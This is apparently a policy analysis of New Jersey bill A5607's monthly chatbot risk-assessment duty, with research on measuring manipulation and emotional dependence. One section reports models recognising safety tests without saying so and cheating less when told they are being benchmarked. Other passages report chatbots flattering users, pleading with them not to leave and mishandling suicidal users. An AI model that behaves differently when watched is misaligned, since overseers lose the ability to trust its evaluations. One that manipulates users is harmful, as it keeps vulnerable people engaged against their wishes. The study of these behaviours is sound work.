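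The drafters cite no experiment to support an hourly notice, and the statement attached to A4732 gives no reason for choosing three hours. The right interval depends on what the notice is supposed to achieve. Reminders could make people more certain that a chatbot is software without making them feel less attached to it or spend less time with it. Researchers would have to measure each effect separately, preferably by randomly assigning some users to receive reminders.

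They would also need a comparison group that saw a different message at the same times. If the man in Trenton went to bed at 11 after seeing a notice, the interruption itself might have been the cause, and a message giving the time could have been just as effective. An hourly reminder that nobody is there might also make a lonely person feel worse. An experiment that measured only minutes of use would miss that harm, and might even count it as a success if the person closed the app.

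## What would the monthly risk assessment require?

Every month, chatbot providers would have to assess their chatbots for risks of harm to users. They would also have to reduce those risks as the Attorney General's rules require, and publish certain information on their websites. The official statement specifies little beyond the monthly schedule. The Attorney General would decide most of the rest, probably including which harms count and how to measure them, so it is too early to know how demanding the assessment would be.

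For people worried about manipulation, this duty could matter more than the limits on data, because a rule could require a companion app to stop sending pleading messages to users who say good night.

### Assess, mitigate, publish

According to the official statement, which Pizarro reproduces, a provider must "assess the chatbot for risks of harm to users on a monthly basis". The statement does not define harm. In the January model, the Attorney General must describe the harms and choose the metrics that every provider would use. A5607 probably works the same way, although its statement mentions the Attorney General's rules only in connection with mitigation.

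The rules could cover a wide range of harms. EPIC's list of documented harms includes psychosis, suicide, financial harm, medical harm, the reinforcement of bias, and "anger or impulsive actions". If the rules covered all of these, a company with a tax-preparation chatbot might have to test whether it encourages delusions. Rules limited to self-harm would miss a chatbot that persuaded retirees to give up their savings.

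In December 2025 Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's Attorney General, led a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general who urged 13 technology companies to fix harmful chatbots. According to Mercer Times' *AG Platkin leads coalition urging tech firms to curb harmful AI chatbot*, they were responding to reports of sexually explicit conversations with children, encouragement of self-harm, and promotion of violence. Platkin also wanted to protect the public from "sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) and delusional behavior". An Attorney General who shared that concern could make flattery one of the risks that providers have to measure, but Platkin's letter does not bind his successors.

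The words "harm to users" may exclude harm to other people. If a chatbot encouraged a man to attack his neighbor, the assessment might not have to consider the risk to the neighbor, because she would not be a user. EPIC's testimony listed violence against others among the harms that justify the bill.

The duty to mitigate depends entirely on the rules. They could require a particular fix, such as removing a feature or referring users to a crisis line, or they could set a target and let each company decide how to meet it. They would also have to set an acceptable level of risk, because no company can eliminate it. For example, any chatbot that will discuss grief may sometimes upset a grieving person. If the rules did not address chatbots' pleas for users to stay, a company could learn from its assessment that the plea keeps lonely people up until 2 a.m. and leave it in place without violating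 this duty.

The publication duty is even less specific. The official statement requires a provider to post "certain information about its chatbot" but gives no schedule. Under the January model, the provider would update that information monthly, and the Attorney General would choose the categories. Winters and colleagues describe this as a duty to publish "key user safety metrics", so they apparently expect results, not just a product description. The rules would determine whether a company had to post its worst results or could post one average that hid a serious problem among teenagers.

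The official statement does not require providers to hire an outside auditor or send their assessments to the state.

### How New Jersey writes rules

The Attorney General would have to follow New Jersey's Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the steps for making state rules:

1. The Attorney General's office drafts the rules and publishes them as a proposal in the New Jersey Register, the state's official journal of rules.
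2. The public has at least 30 days to comment.
3. The office answers the comments and decides whether to change the proposal. A substantial change requires another round of comments.
4. The office publishes the final rules, which normally take effect that day.

A proposed rule generally expires if the agency doesn't adopt it within a year. The Legislature can also invalidate a rule it finds inconsistent with its intent in passing the law.

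These steps could take only a few months, but drafting the rules beforehand can take much longer. For example, the governor signed New Jersey's general privacy law in January 2024 and it took effect a year later, but the state did not publish proposed rules until June 2025. The rules for A5607 could be harder to write, because the Attorney General would need to decide how to measure harms as different as fraud and emotional dependence.

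The official statement gives the Attorney General no deadline for writing rules. *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* describes a separate New Jersey bill on AI-altered real estate advertisements that would give the Real Estate Commission one year to write its rules and let officials start before the law took effect. Similar language in A5607 would shorten any period in which the law applied without rules.

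### What would providers owe before the rules exist?

If A5607 took effect before the rules did, providers would have no mitigation requirements to follow. They would also have no publication requirements to follow if New Jersey kept the model's wording, which ties the content of those postings to the rules.

The start date for the monthly assessments is less clear. The official statement places the duty directly on providers, which suggests they would have to start at once, using their own definition of harm and their own tests. In the model legislation, however, a provider must assess its chatbot "according to metrics as set forth in rules", and a company could argue that it has no duty until those metrics exist. The Legislature could settle this by delaying the first assessment until, say, 90 days after the rules are final.

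A cautious company would start before the rules are in place, perhaps by keeping a short monthly record of which version of the chatbot it tested, how it tested it, what it found and what it changed. The bill's liability section does not appear to depend on the rules, so someone injured before then could sue. The record might help the company show that its chatbot did not cause the injury, but it could also help the injured person if it showed that the company had known about the problem for months.

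### What changed in the June revision?

When Winters and colleagues revised the model in June, they rewrote this whole part of it. A5607 follows the older text.

| | A5607's official statement | January model | June revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to assess | Monthly | Monthly | No interval |
| Risks to assess | "Risks of harm to users" | Harms that the Attorney General describes | Death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive usage |
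| Duty to reduce risks | For all users, as the rules require | For all users, as the rules require | For minors only, by disabling risky features |
| How often to publish | Not stated | Monthly | At least quarterly |

The June text defines its terms fairly narrowly. A psychiatric emergency counts only if it results in urgent medical treatment. Compulsive usage is persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, eating, working or socializing. A student who sleeps three hours a night because he can't stop chatting would meet that definition, but someone who chats for an hour every evening without such effects would not.

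The June text sets a quarterly deadline for publishing information about the assessment, but it doesn't clearly require a new assessment each quarter. Most companies would probably run one anyway to have something to post, though a company might try to post its January results again in April.

A5607 has three advantages over the June revision. It would require more frequent assessments, and it could cover harms that the revision leaves out, such as financial scams and sexual exploitation. Most importantly, it would require companies to reduce risks for adults. Under the June text, a company that found its app was making adults emotionally dependent would have to publish information about the assessment, but that part of the text would not require it to change the app. Under A5607, the Attorney General could require a change.

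A5607 would guarantee less than the June text. An Attorney General writing rules under A5607 could omit emotional dependence and compulsive usage, the two harms on the June list most closely connected with manipulation. A5607's duty to mitigate would let an Attorney General make companies disable risky features for minors, whereas the June text requires companies to do so.

The June text also leaves the metrics and the details of forbidden features to the Attorney General, so companies would still have to wait for rules. But it would give them a much better idea of what to prepare for. New Jersey could get most of the benefits of both versions by amending A5607 to list the harms in the June text as a minimum, while keeping the monthly schedule and the protection for adults.

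The drafters do not explain the change in either version. They may have decided that a monthly assessment was too burdensome, or that specific harms would be easier to enforce and to defend in court. Both versions state the aim of surviving constitutional challenges, so that aim doesn't show which reason is right. It is also unclear why New Jersey's sponsors used the January text four months after the drafters had replaced it. EPIC evidently still finds that text acceptable, since it testified for the bill.

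### A model update in the middle of the month

Companies can change their chatbots at any time, which complicates a monthly schedule. The calendar below shows a company replacing the model underlying its companion app on March 16, after the Attorney General's rules have taken effect. It assumes those rules do not specifically address updates.

| Date | What happens | What the bill would require |
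|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The company assesses its chatbot | This satisfies the duty for March |
| March 5 | It posts the required information online | Monthly posting, if New Jersey kept the January model's interval |
| March 16 | It switches every user to a new model | No new assessment yet |
| March 20 | Users complain that the chatbot now praises them for skipping meals | Mitigation, if the rules cover this risk and apply between assessments |
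| April 3 or April 30 | The next assessment is due | The date depends on what "monthly" means |

If "monthly" means within a month of the last assessment, the company would have to assess the new model by April 3, 18 days after releasing it. If it means once in each calendar month, the company could wait 45 days, until April 30. Until then, the information on its website would describe a model that nobody was using anymore.

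Under the calendar-month reading, a new model could go unassessed for longer. A company could assess its chatbot on March 1, release a new model on March 2, and not assess it until April 30, 59 days after the release. The Attorney General could close this gap with a rule requiring an assessment before any significant update. That rule would need a careful definition of "significant", because even a small change to a chatbot's standing instructions can alter how it treats people.

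The rules would also need to address providers that run several models at once. Many assistants let users choose among models, and companies often test a new version on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. One assessment per chatbot could miss the version that causes the most problems.

### A furniture store with a rented chatbot

The monthly assessment would be difficult for a small business that buys its chatbot from a vendor. A furniture store in Red Bank, for example, might pay a software vendor for a chatbot to answer questions about sofas and deliveries. As a provider, the store would have to complete the assessment each month, even though it cannot inspect the model and may not know which model the vendor uses.

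A realistic month for the store might look like this:

- In the first week, the vendor sends the results of its own tests and lists any changes since the previous month.
- In the second week, an employee types a set of test questions into the store's chatbot, including a few from an imaginary customer in distress, and saves the answers.
- In the third week, the employee reviews complaints and any conversations that the vendor's software has flagged.
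- By the end of the month, the store signs and files a short assessment and updates the information on its website.

If this took four hours a month, the store would spend 48 hours a year assessing a chatbot that mostly answers questions about sofas. Missing a month could bring a penalty. The store would also depend on the vendor to report changes to the model. If the vendor changed it on the 20th without telling anyone, the store's assessment would be out of date and it would have no way to know.

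Perkins Coie, writing about a New York chatbot bill, points out that one firm may build a chatbot's underlying model, another may adapt it, a third may install it and a fourth may present it to the public. If A5607 made each of these firms a provider, all four might have to assess the same chatbot. The firm that built the model could test it thoroughly without knowing that it would be used to sell furniture. The firm presenting the chatbot to the public would know how customers use it but could do little to change it.

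The Attorney General could make this much easier by letting one firm's assessment count for the others, so the store would only have to check its own settings and complaints. New Jersey already requires agencies to consider lighter rules for small businesses, generally those with fewer than 100 full-time employees. However, the Attorney General probably could not let the store assess its chatbot only once a year, because the statute would set the monthly schedule, and an agency cannot override a statute by rule.

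### Is a month the right interval?

The main argument for frequent assessments is that chatbots keep changing after release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that a chatbot that was safe at launch "may become harmful after ingesting new data". In opposing the Illinois bill based on the model's liability section, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also argues that AI systems change through updates and retraining, and that nobody can predict every failure before release. NetChoice uses this to argue against strict liability, which makes a company pay for injuries even if it took all reasonable care. But if companies can't find every problem before release, they have good reason to keep looking afterward.

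That argument supports repeated assessments but doesn't show that monthly is the best interval. Ross Barnes, who founded a British AI consulting firm and supports treating chatbots as products, told Giella that rules should not lock in today's technology "because the capability moves every quarter". If big changes come quarterly, the June model's schedule might be enough. A California bill, SB 1119, would require child-safety risk assessments only once a year, according to a California Legislature analysis.

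Some harmful changes, however, would be over before a monthly assessment found them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it. Testing updates before release would do more to prevent such mistakes than testing on a fixed date.

The strongest practical reason for a fixed schedule is ease of enforcement. Officials can check whether a company has completed 12 assessments in a year. If the duty applied only after significant updates, companies could avoid it by calling their updates minor. A reasonable compromise would combine a test before every major release with a fuller assessment each quarter, but the bill would have to be amended to allow it.

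### Cost and box-ticking

On the day the committee approved A5607, another Assembly committee heard business objections to three other AI bills. Seewald (2026) reports in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* that Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association said the costs of those bills would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies. He also warned that some companies might stop offering certain products in New Jersey. His objection applies at least as well to A5607, because its duties would also fall on businesses that don't develop AI.

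Different state requirements could multiply the cost. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states in 2026 and describe the resulting requirements as increasingly fragmented. A company might have to measure emotional dependence one way for New Jersey and another for Vermont.

Supporters can reply that much of the cost comes at the beginning. Once a company has built automated tests, rerunning them is relatively cheap, and large developers already test their models before release. This is a good answer for OpenAI but less convincing for the furniture store, unless the store could rely on its vendor's tests.

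A monthly deadline could also make the assessment a formality. A company that has to file 12 reports a year may reuse last month's report with a new date. It would also be assessing itself, and would have good reasons to avoid finding problems, because a bad result could embarrass the company if it had to publish it and could help an injured user's lawyer. Required metrics would make it harder to reuse old reports or avoid finding problems, because every company would have to run the same tests and outsiders could compare the results. But companies could then train their chatbots to do well on those tests without making them much safer.

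Independent audits would help, but lawmakers have been reluctant to require them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reports that an early draft of California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, included third-party audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill. For A5607, it would be cheaper to require companies to keep their test records and let the Attorney General inspect them.

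### Would companies have to read private chats?

To look for harm, companies may have to examine what people tell their chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that under SB 243, companies may need to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and could end up keeping sensitive information about users' mental health. The problem could be worse under A5607, which covers nearly every kind of chatbot and does not limit the assessment to suicide.

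The January model allows this monitoring by exempting safety work from its limits on profiling, and the June revision keeps that exemption. But neither version limits how many conversations a company may review or which employees may read them, and neither requires the company to remove names first. The security requirements, the ban on selling chat logs and the limit on keeping them would still apply, but they would not stop an employee from reading private conversations, such as a user's account of his divorce.

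Companies could do much of the assessment less intrusively. They could test a chatbot with invented users instead of reading real conversations. They could also use software to count warning signs across many chats and report only the totals. If a person had to read real chats, the company could draw a small random sample and remove identifying details. These methods would not fully show what happens to real people, especially if the harm develops over months. But the Attorney General could require companies to try them first, which would address much of the privacy objection.

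The safety exemption may not cover children's chats, because it is part of the definition of profiling and does not clearly apply to the model's separate rule on parental consent. If a company discovered that a user was 12 and lacked a parent's consent, that rule, read literally, would bar the company from analyzing her past conversations for signs of self-harm. The drafters almost certainly did not want that result, and the Legislature could prevent it by adding a safety exception to the rule on children's data.

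## Can manipulation and emotional dependence be measured every month?

A provider could measure many manipulative tactics every month by running a few hundred test conversations and counting how often its chatbot uses them. Emotional dependence is harder to track because it develops over weeks and is affected by the user's life as well as the chatbot. Only a company with tens of thousands of chats a month could tell whether the rarest harms, such as a chatbot mishandling a suicidal crisis, were getting worse.

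Researchers have studied manipulation and emotional dependence by sending scripted messages to language models, auditing companion apps on the market, and following chatbot users over time. A company could draw on all of this work for its monthly assessment, but much of it measures what a chatbot writes, which is only a proxy for harm to the user.

### Scripted tests of language models

In a scripted test, researchers send the same prompts to several models and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, three of which also served as judges, with 660 prompts meant to draw out six bad behaviors. One is "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. On average, 48 percent of replies showed the behavior the prompt was meant to draw out. User retention appeared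 in 77 percent of the relevant replies and sycophancy, or dishonest agreement with the user, in 13 percent.

Those figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter manipulation, because the prompts were designed to provoke it. The test also used one prompt and one reply at a time, and it could not include the private instructions that companies add to their products. A companion app built on one of these models could behave much better or much worse than the model did in the test.

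*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts to test whether four models encourage companionship or maintain boundaries. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

Newer tests use longer conversations, which catch more failures. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,300 pairs of invented users and companions. One model played the user and pushed the companion toward a harmful behavior, such as manipulation or control. The model playing the companion was not told what was being tested. Across ten models, the share of conversations in which the companion failed rose from 9.8 percent with one exchange to 28.1 percent with seven. In 84 percent of the seven-exchange failures, the companion's first reply was fine, so a company that tested its chatbot with single messages would miss most of them.

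Flattery also builds up over a conversation. *FIGS*, a September 2026 test of eight recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, found that 94 percent of sycophantic failures came after the first reply. In the same test, telling the models to put accuracy first reduced flattery in all eight but made seven of them worse at giving reassurance when the user deserved it. The Attorney General's rules would need to cover both flattery and deserved reassurance, because a company scored only on flattery could improve its score by making its chatbot cold.

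Flattery and friendliness need separate measurements too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models and found all of them sycophantic, with no trend over time. By contrast, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much their responses encouraged a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

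The most detailed recent test of how chatbots handle crises is *DistressBench* (2026), from the AI company Scale AI. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed what a good reply to each should do. The best of 25 models met 88.4 percent of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 percent. The clinicians' own replies met 98.7 percent. In 35 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step in directing the person to help. A company that reported only how often its chatbot noticed suicidal users would therefore overstate how well the chatbot responds to them.

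Scripted tests are the easiest of these methods to repeat every month, and they can detect a change as soon as a company updates its model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the updated version of GPT-5 scored 97 percent on an automated test of how ChatGPT handles emotional reliance, up from 50 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these scores don't describe ordinary conversations. It also wrote the scoring standard. But the company could run the same test on every new version and would quickly notice if the score fell back to 50.

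In CompanionSafe, the judge model agreed almost perfectly with human reviewers on whether a conversation was safe, but software did much worse at sorting replies into 13 kinds of harm. On manipulation, the best system scored 46 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and three existing safety filters scored zero. Testing for one named tactic, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye, would be more reliable than using software to look for "manipulation" in general.

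### What if the model recognizes the test?

A scripted test is useful only if a model responds to an imaginary user as it would to a real one, but many models can distinguish the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with accuracy well above chance in all six.

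Models often recognize a test without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes UK government testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. A company therefore could not rule out that its model had recognized a test just because the transcript contained no remark such as "this looks like a test".

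Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. In November, the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days and did not involve a lonely user, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a companion chatbot reacted the same way, a company could report that it almost never begged people to stay, even if it often did so with real users.

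Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The study looked at agents doing long tasks, but companion chatbots could have the same problem. For example, a chatbot that mistook a test of how it responds to goodbyes for a test of acting ability might plead with the user to stay more than it normally does.

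Test scores may therefore overstate or understate how safe a chatbot is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. That would be hard for an app company, so a simpler check would be to compare test results with real use. If a chatbot pleaded with users to stay in 2 percent of scripted goodbyes but 20 percent of real ones, the company should report the 20 percent figure. This would require access to real chats, but software could read only the user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply.

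### Audits of companion apps

The pleading character in the Trenton example has real counterparts. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps by saying goodbye to each 200 times. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the reply by hand.

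| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The only app that never did this was Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, so companion apps can avoid the behavior. The often-quoted average of 37 percent excludes Flourish.

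De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say "one more thing" first, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that line's effect, and some people who got more controlling replies stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

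This is good evidence that the tactics hold people against their wishes, at least briefly, but weaker evidence of harm. An extra 82 seconds matters little by itself, and a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show what happens to someone who hears the same plea every night for a year. An audit therefore measures a proxy for harm, as DarkBench does, but it has the big advantage of testing the finished app, including its hidden instructions.

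A company or an outsider could easily repeat this audit every month, but the sample size would limit which changes they could detect. With 200 goodbyes a month and a rate like Character.ai's, a change of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance. About 50 goodbyes a month would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

The risk is that companies would fix only goodbyes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) provides a broader checklist for auditing companion apps. Its yes-or-no questions include whether the app presents the companion as hungry or tired, and whether the companion claims a personal history in the physical world. It also has an open question for any dark pattern the others miss. An employee could go through such a list after each update.

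Most audits also begin with a new account, while the users at greatest risk may have had the same companion for months. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu et al., 2026) compared Replika, Character.AI and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 in conversations with vulnerable people. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere, which a five-minute audit would have missed. A company could keep a few dozen test accounts running from month to month and check each one after an update.

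### Studies of users

Finding out whether a chatbot makes people dependent requires studying the people who use it. The best-known trial, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, was a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They expected voice mode to make a difference, or at least were surprised when it didn't. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding that no assigned condition had a significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent.

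The researchers did not control how long people chatted, so their results don't show that heavy use causes dependence; lonely people may instead chat more. A company could report hours of use as a warning sign, but not as a count of people harmed.

Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a chatbot's design affects its users. They altered a model's internal activity to increase or reduce behavior aimed at forming a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. People with the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and about 10 points higher on feeling understood. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

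In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing over the month, even as people grew sadder about conversations ending. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would have missed the growing attachment. Attachment was strongest at moderate settings, which people found more likable than extreme ones. A company that toned down an overbearing character might therefore make its users more attached to it.

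The newer trials do not all agree:

- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The title gives the main result.
- A trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.
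- *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day in the comparison group. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The longer break had the effects in the title.

The trial with word games may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The trial on giving up AI was larger, with 2,895 participants, but it removed every use of an assistant at once, from homework help to personal confessions, so a company can't use the result to decide which feature to change. Together, these trials make it plausible that chatbots affect people's social lives, but the size of the effect probably depends on the product and the user.

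None of them would fit easily into a monthly assessment. A four-week trial takes the whole month, and the company may have replaced the model before anyone analyzes the results. A more practical method would be to release each update to a random half of users, keep the rest on the old version for a few weeks, and ask both groups the same short questions, such as how sad they feel when a conversation ends and whether they have lost sleep or time with friends because of chatting. The second question is closer to actual harm. Because the groups would be random, a clear difference between them would suggest that the update caused it. Without a comparison group, the company could blame the model for a seasonal rise in loneliness in December.

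Some harms would still take too long to appear in a monthly assessment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of them answered the second survey. The analysis corrects for this, but nobody can be sure how the other 743 were doing. A company's monthly survey would also lose people, possibly including those who were worst off.

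### What real chats can reveal

Large providers have data that outside researchers lack. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for users who showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so each group would include about 1.2 million people.

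OpenAI could produce such figures every month, but they would be easy to misread. They count people who may be struggling, many of whom probably were before they used ChatGPT. A rise could mean the chatbot was doing harm, or that more struggling people were turning to it. OpenAI also warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its methods keep changing. The more useful number for a monthly assessment is how often the chatbot responded badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that its update cut bad responses by about 80 percent in conversations showing emotional reliance.

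Even experts don't always agree on which chatbot answers are bad. When clinicians reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Dependence can also be impossible to see in a single message. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined companion transcripts and describes people who came to depend on a chatbot after repeatedly confiding in it and receiving support. One user kept asking a "Psychologist" character for guidance about a girl he liked, a pattern that was worrying even though each request was ordinary. OpenAI similarly describes signs of self-harm as "subtle, spread across messages". A company looking for dependence would need to sample weeks of a user's history, which is much more intrusive than sampling single messages.

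### How many chats would a company need to check?

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 chats, a companion app discourages a distressed user from seeking help. After an update, the rate doubles to 2 in 1,000. The company checks a random sample of chats each month, with at most one per user.

A sample of 1,000 chats would be almost useless. The company would expect to find one bad chat before the update and two after it, and it would have a 14 percent chance of finding none after the update. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, it would need to check about 23,500 chats each month.

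Few companies would pay people to read that many chats, so most would use software instead. The table assumes the software catches 90 percent of the bad chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Chats checked | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Bad chats among them | 24 | 47 |
| Bad chats flagged | 21 | 42 |
| Harmless chats flagged by mistake | 235 | 235 |
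| Total flagged | 256 | 277 |

The harm has doubled, but the number of flagged chats has risen by only 8 percent, which could easily be chance. Detecting the doubling from the total number of flags alone would require about 222,000 chats a month. More than nine out of ten flags in the first month are mistakes, even though the software correctly classifies about 99 percent of harmless chats. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

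The company would do better to have trained people read the 250 or so flagged chats and discard the mistakes. A sample of about 26,000 chats would then be enough, if the readers were always right. Human review would also guard against errors that arise because a new model may write in a different style, which could make the software less accurate. If the software's error rate on harmless chats rose from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, it would flag about 23 more of them. That is slightly more than the increase caused by a real doubling of the harm, so without human review the company could report a rise in harm that hadn't happened.

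This kind of counting is realistic for OpenAI and the larger companion apps, but not for the furniture store in Red Bank. If the store's chatbot had 400 conversations a month, it would need almost five years to collect 23,500. If its vendor pooled chats from all its customers, 60 stores of that size would produce enough in a month.

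## How do other laws restrict manipulative chatbots and require risk reviews?

Several states have banned particular kinds of manipulative chatbot talk, but only when the user is a child. A5607 mostly avoids such bans. Other laws require companion apps to respond properly to suicidal users, and a few bills share A5607's template or its liability language. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. By November, Gluck and Fryc had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

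### Laws that name the tactics

Washington enacted HB 2225 in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques", as Mayer Brown (2026) quotes it. These are techniques that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) gives eight examples:

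- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- praising the user excessively to build attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the user to hide things from parents or other trusted adults
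- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The word "including" introduces the list, so a court could apply the ban to a tactic that isn't on it.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on the same day, has a shorter list. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its companion from answering a goodbye with "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or from otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. It must also prevent rewards meant to maximize the time users spend with the companion, and lies about what the companion is. A separate rule covers statements that simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence on the user.

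Washington's and Oregon's bans on these tactics protect only users under 18, but they differ on when a company must treat someone as a minor. Washington's ban applies if the company knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", a phrase the law does not define. Oregon's applies if the company "has reason to believe" the user is a minor. If a girl mentions her eighth-grade homework, the company probably has reason to believe she is a minor, so Oregon's ban would apply, but in Washington the company could argue that it still didn't know.

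Neither law would help the man in Trenton if he moved west, because he is 45. If he had a 15-year-old daughter who used the same app and the company knew her age, both states would require the company to prevent replies like "Please don't leave me alone."

Laws that list specific tactics can miss effective ones. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot that said it had "one more thing" to say kept people about six times as long as one that said a polite goodbye. That line expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy, so Oregon's rule on goodbyes doesn't clearly cover it. Washington's example about discouraging breaks might, although a company could argue that the line has nothing to do with an emotional relationship.

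New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. ABC News reports that companions may not use flattery, encourage secrecy, or suggest to a child that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. The law takes effect on January 1.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a 12-year-old shows a companion chatbot her poem and it replies that the last line is beautiful, the reply may be flattery or just an ordinary answer. A5607's limits on data avoid this problem.

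### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause "significant harm" to someone or be reasonably likely to.

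The harm threshold makes the ban hard to apply to companion apps. A chatbot's plea that keeps a user online for another minute would almost certainly not cause significant harm. A year of pleas that led the user to lose sleep and then a job might meet the threshold, but a regulator would have to show that the pleas distorted the user's decisions and that the user wasn't simply lonely and fond of the app. Washington's law doesn't require proof of such harm before the state can act against a prohibited tactic.

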